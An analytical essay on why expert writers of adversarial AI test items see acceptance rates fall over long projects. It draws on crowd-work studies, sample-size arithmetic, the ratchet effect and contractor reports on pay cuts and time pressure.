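A writer's acceptance rate might fall from 60% in March to 40% in June for several reasons. The writer may be putting less care into each item, which is called effort drift, because of fatigue or because they have learned how little work will get an item through review. Or they may be trying as hard as ever but have run out of ideas, since writers usually find a model's most obvious weaknesses early. The buyer may also have switched to a stronger target model, so that the same effort gets fewer items accepted.

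| Cause | What the records would probably show | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More slips late in long sessions, fewer after time off | Compare items from before and after a break |
| Learning the least work that passes | Less time per item, and faults that routine review misses | Have an expert solve a random sample in full |
| Running out of ideas | More time per item, and sound items that resemble earlier ones | Give the writer a new topic |
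| A stronger target model | Most writers' rates fall on the same date | Run the new items on the old model |

The clearest and least expensive test is to run a writer's new items on an old model. If items written in June defeat the March model as often as the March items did, the writer hasn't got worse at finding weaknesses. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so the buyer should run each batch on both the old and current models while the old one is still available.

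Reviewers' rejections are harder to interpret. Suppose that reviewers see only the items the target model fails, and that they catch every flaw. If 80% of a writer's submissions are sound and the model fails on three quarters of those, the buyer accepts 60% of submissions. If a new model fails on only half of the sound items, acceptance drops to 40%. If both models are marked as failing 95% of the flawed items, the share of flawed items among those sent to reviewers also rises, from 24% to 32%. Reviewers would think the writer had become careless, although the writer's work had not changed. To measure care, the buyer has to review a random sample of everything the writer submits, including items the model solved.

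### Months of labelling

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of long-run crowd work, found that workers' accuracy changed little over time. It examined about nine million pieces of work that people on Mechanical Turk did for an image dataset over three to nine months. They described parts of pictures, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked the questions and answers. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Checkers also became about 25% faster.

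Hata and colleagues found that the writing did become more repetitive. The share of two-word sequences that were unique within a pair of consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. They classed about 7% of the people writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions as doing the minimum. One of these workers eventually submitted sentences that were true of almost any picture, which an accuracy check would not catch.

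The researchers ran an experiment to find out why quality was so stable, using 1,134 people who judged whether descriptions matched pictures. Each person's rating came from known-answer checks. The researchers randomly set the rating needed for acceptance at either 96% or 70%, and showed only some people how their rating compared with it. Average ratings were between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and the required rating had no significant effect. Even people who knew that 70% was enough averaged about 94%, which counts against the idea that everyone learns to do the least that passes.

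People who couldn't meet the strict standard tended to leave. Of the 267 who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. A buyer who raises the standard and then sees better work may therefore have lost the weaker writers without improving anyone's writing.

Hata and colleagues also found that a person's average accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for guessing that everyone was average. Those five tasks contained about 70 questions, so five expert items are much weaker evidence. For a writer with a true acceptance rate of 60%, the rate over five items has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

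### Fading attention

Attention seems more fragile when people have to watch for something rare. In *Enhancing Crowdworkers’ Vigilance*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues had people watch four pictures of cartoon animals for 40 minutes. One picture changed about every four seconds, and the viewers had to click on a duck that would appear only once. Raising the bonus for the duck helped but was expensive. Adding some goats, worth one cent each, only to keep people watching was much cheaper.

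With ten goats at random times and a ten-cent bonus for the duck, 67% of people caught the duck, at an average cost of 17.6 cents per person. Getting the same result without goats cost 94 cents. Another version added goats more often when a person had missed one or hadn't seen one for a while, and 81% caught the duck at a cost of 24 cents. Reaching 81% with a duck bonus alone would cost an estimated $2.39, but that would require a bonus of about $2.90, and the largest bonus tested was $2.

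Reviewers are in a similar position when flawed items are rare. Planted errors may therefore help keep them alert as well as give them a financial reason to look. The buyer could also plant more errors for a reviewer who has just missed one.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found signs of fading attention in three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Two of the three annotators accounted for most of the increase, and from the fifth batch on they also produced more runs of five or more identical labels. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same batches.

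Long runs of the same label could come from the mix of texts as well as from inattentive labelling, which is how the researchers interpret them. If three labels were equally common and the texts came in random order, someone who labelled every text correctly would average runs of 1.5. If one label were correct for 60% of the texts and the others for 20% each, the average would rise to about 1.8, even if the person were just as careful.

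The sentiment study conflicts less with Hata and colleagues' results than it appears to. Hata and colleagues averaged over hundreds of people, so a decline in a minority of them would barely change the average, and neither would a slump at the end of a long evening. They also left out anyone who quit before 100 tasks. They suggest they may have seen so little fatigue because Mechanical Turk workers can stop whenever they are tired, but an expert working to a deadline has less freedom to do so.

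### Why writing may be different

Writing adversarial items gets harder over a long project because writers use up their easy ideas, whereas a labeller's five-hundredth picture is no harder than the first. The workers who wrote questions about pictures for Hata and colleagues are the closest comparison, and their work lost more variety than that of the workers who wrote descriptions. But they didn't have to write questions that a model would get wrong, and each new picture gave them something new to ask about.

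Dzieza interviewed a linguist who had worked steadily for a year writing rubrics. Late in 2025, models began to find the right papers however obscure the theory or language, and the linguist, who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, was lucky to submit one. Everyone else on the project had the same experience. That suggests the models had improved, although a whole group can also run out of ideas at about the same time. Running the later tasks on an older model would have shown which explanation was right.

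### A trial of training and feedback

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* tested whether training and feedback lead people to write harder questions. The researchers randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four groups, all of which wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages:

- The baseline group only wrote questions.
- The explanation group also wrote one to three sentences on how to reach each answer and what made the question hard.
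- The expert-feedback group took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three small rounds. After each round, three experts graded at least four questions per writer, and the best 80% of writers continued.
- The crowd-feedback group followed the same steps, but experts graded only the first round. After that, the top 20% of writers did the grading.

Graders considered whether each question was clear, how closely someone would have to read the passage, how creative the question was and whether the wrong options were tempting. Writers then saw how they compared with the average, which of their questions were ambiguous, and which were their best and worst. Only a fifth of the people who completed the tutorial reached the final round.

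Each group produced about 1,500 questions for the final comparison. The researchers collected ten answers to each of 500 questions per group, and compared people's accuracy with that of two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. The fairest comparison uses only the questions on which everyone agreed, since this leaves out most of the ambiguous ones.

| Group | Unanimous questions | People's lead over RoBERTa | People's lead over UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
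|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 340 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 |
| Explanations | 307 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 |
| Crowd feedback | 277 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 271 | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $3.76 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled people's lead over both models. The evidence that it beats crowd feedback is weaker. For RoBERTa, the expert-feedback and crowd-feedback groups differ by about four points, with a standard error of about three. But UnifiedQA's results differ in the same direction, and experts graded much more consistently than the crowd did. The crowd-feedback group's questions also became harder mainly between the first and second rounds, the only stage when experts did the grading.

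The result also depends on excluding disputed questions. On the full sample, people got 92.8% of the expert-feedback questions right and 95.9% of the baseline ones. Their lead over RoBERTa was still larger with expert feedback (12.2 points versus 8.7), but their lead over UnifiedQA was not (3.0 versus 3.3). Some of the extra difficulty of the expert-feedback questions therefore affected people too.

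Asking writers for explanations failed, probably because nobody checked or rewarded their quality, so writers learned to do the least work that would pass. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others. Nearly all of these were trivial, such as a remark that the question required good knowledge.

Writers with expert feedback also used generic questions more often, such as asking which of several statements is true. These made up 15% of their questions, compared with 3% in the baseline group, even though creativity was one of the grading criteria. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from subtler answer options, which averaged 9.1 words instead of 3.7. A buyer running a long project should watch for repetition, because a group that has learned one good format may keep using it.

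The high cost of expert feedback is mostly a start-up cost. Each question cost $4.23 including the experts' time, but after training the price was $1.75, the same as in the baseline group. Training added about $3,900, which would come to 39 cents per question over 10,000 questions, provided the same writers kept up their standard.

The trial doesn't separate the effects of the tutorial, the feedback and the removal of weaker writers, because the expert-feedback group had all three. QuALITY's rounds also combined feedback and exclusion. If writers' true acceptance rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, keeping only the best fifth raises the average by 14 points, even if nobody learns anything. Hata and colleagues found that quality stayed stable, which makes selection a plausible explanation for the improvement. A buyer could measure the effect of feedback by selecting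 writers as usual after each round, then sending detailed feedback to a random half of those who remain.

### Detecting a fall in acceptance

Suppose a writer has an established acceptance rate *p*₀ and the buyer wants to detect a fall to *p*₁. The number of items needed is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here *z*α sets the false-alarm rate and *z*β sets the power, which is the chance of catching a real fall. For 5% false alarms and 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% then takes about 37 items, with an alarm if 17 or fewer pass. At four hours per item, that is 148 hours, or about 12 weeks for a writer who submits three items a week, and many expert writers never submit 37 items to one project.

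A sample of ten items is too small to reliably detect a fall in a writer's acceptance rate from 60% to 40%. If the buyer sets the alarm at three or fewer acceptances, the false-alarm rate is about 5%, but the buyer catches only 38% of such falls. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 150 items. These figures assume that the buyer knows the earlier rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from past work, detecting the fall to 40% takes about 76 items from before the suspected fall and 76 from after it. A buyer that tests 20 writers every quarter should also expect about one false alarm per quarter.

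Pooling writers' results helps detect a decline when the cause affects everyone. Twenty writers who each submit three items a week produce 60 in total, so a general fall in their rate from 60% to 40% should show up within a week. The buyer should compare the same writers over time, because the average also falls when good writers leave. Pooled figures show almost nothing about individuals, because if one writer in 20 falls from 60% to 40%, the group's rate drops by only one point.

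Reviewers' standards may also have changed. To check, the buyer can mix 30 items that passed in the first month into the current queue and assign them to reviewers who haven't seen them. If the reviewers reject nine of them, they have probably become stricter, or the earlier reviewers were too lenient. Running the same 30 items on the current target model shows how much harder it has become to defeat.

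Rotating writers between topics tests whether they have run out of ideas and helps them if they have. The buyer can move a random half of the writers to a new topic for a month and leave the rest on the old one. If only the writers who moved improve, they had probably run out of ideas or become bored with the old topic. Their first few items may be worse while they learn the new topic, so the buyer shouldn't judge the change too early.

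Topic quotas, which limit how many items the buyer will accept on each topic, protect variety more directly. But they lower acceptance rates, because writers have to leave the topics where they have been most successful. A buyer who sets quotas should expect this drop and pay more for items on less familiar topics.

### The ratchet effect

If a buyer responds to good work by demanding more for the same money, people learn to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

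Suppose a buyer pays $360 per item because items usually take four hours, but one writer can produce a sound item in three. Working 40 hours a week at that speed, the writer earns $4,800 a week, or $120 an hour. After four weeks the buyer notices and cuts the fee to $270, so the writer now earns $90 an hour. If the writer had submitted ten items a week and taken ten hours off, the fee would have stayed at $360.

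For someone who values spare time at $60 an hour, working at full speed is worth $600 a week more than holding back before the cut and $600 a week less after it, so holding back is the better choice if the project continues for more than four weeks after the cut. The prospect of future work gives writers a reason to be careful, but if the buyer can change the terms, it also gives them a reason to hide how fast they can work.

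Writers can hide discoveries in the same way. If a writer finds a reliable weakness in the target model and expects the buyer to stop paying for items that exploit it once it becomes obvious, the writer can earn more by submitting those items slowly, mixed in with others. A separate payment for reporting a new weakness would give the writer a reason to reveal it at once.

The buyer can reduce the ratchet effect by guaranteeing the fee for an agreed number of items. It can then base the next fee on the average time writers need, so that nobody's own speed has much effect on their future pay. Averaging works less well in a group of three or four specialists, because each person's speed still noticeably affects the average.

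### What contractors report

Contractors have good reason to expect terms to worsen over a project. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about working for Mercor said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. One worker joined a project almost identical to an earlier one, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model, with no extra time. A retail expert's limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked chatbots how to rework her request so that they couldn't answer it, and asked another chatbot to make it sound more human.

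Data companies don't always plan these changes. According to Dzieza, a laboratory may ask for slightly different data partway through a project, so each task takes longer than the data company allowed for in its quote. The company then cuts pay or tells people to hurry.

Time pressure also makes the records a buyer would use to diagnose changes in effort less reliable. Another worker read instructions with the timer off, and finished slow tasks without pay because he feared losing his place on the project. His recorded times would have made him look faster than he was, and a manager could mistake that for skill or corner-cutting. If managers use such times to set the next limit, the unpaid work will make a tighter limit look reasonable.

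Projects can also stop without warning. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* describes a Mercor project called Musen, where contractors analysed videos for platforms such as Instagram. They had expected it to last until December, but some reported sudden pauses and cuts to their promised hours. Dzieza describes what appears to be the same project, which Mercor ended in November 2025, inviting thousands of people to do the same job under a new name for $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

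This uncertainty reduces what a careless writer has to lose. In the earlier audit example, a writer with 17 more items to come had $510 at stake. If the project has a 10% chance of stopping after each item, the expected value of that future work falls to about $225, and the share of items the buyer has to audit rises from 16% to 31%. Pay cuts reduce the amount at stake further. They may also drive away the best writers first, since those writers often have other offers.

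Unclear standards make careful work hard, even for people who want to do it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the US trade union CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. Only 14% of those surveyed said the measures they had to meet to stay in good standing were completely clear. About 69% had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short for accurate work. Some workers also said they received no explanation when a reviewer rejected their work, so they didn't know what to improve.

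A former contractor for the platform Outlier told the union about a project that gave people two hours to make a model fail and paid nothing if they didn't succeed. Someone who has found only a doubtful failure near the end of that time can submit it or go unpaid. Paying for honest attempts would make it easier to leave the doubtful item out.

Based on more than 35 expert interviews, the German development agency GIZ (2026) similarly links the automated management of data work to uncertainty and strain. But none of these reports measured work quality. The median wage in the union's survey was $15 an hour, so most respondents did different work from the experts who write difficult items. People with complaints may also have been more willing to take part. Yin, Chen and Sun's experiment with a falling bonus is better evidence that pay cuts harm quality, although it used only short, simple tasks.

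A buyer could test the effect on expert writers directly by promising a random half of them a fixed fee and four weeks' notice of any pause, and leaving the others on ordinary terms. Experts who don't know which group wrote each item could then check a sample from both groups.
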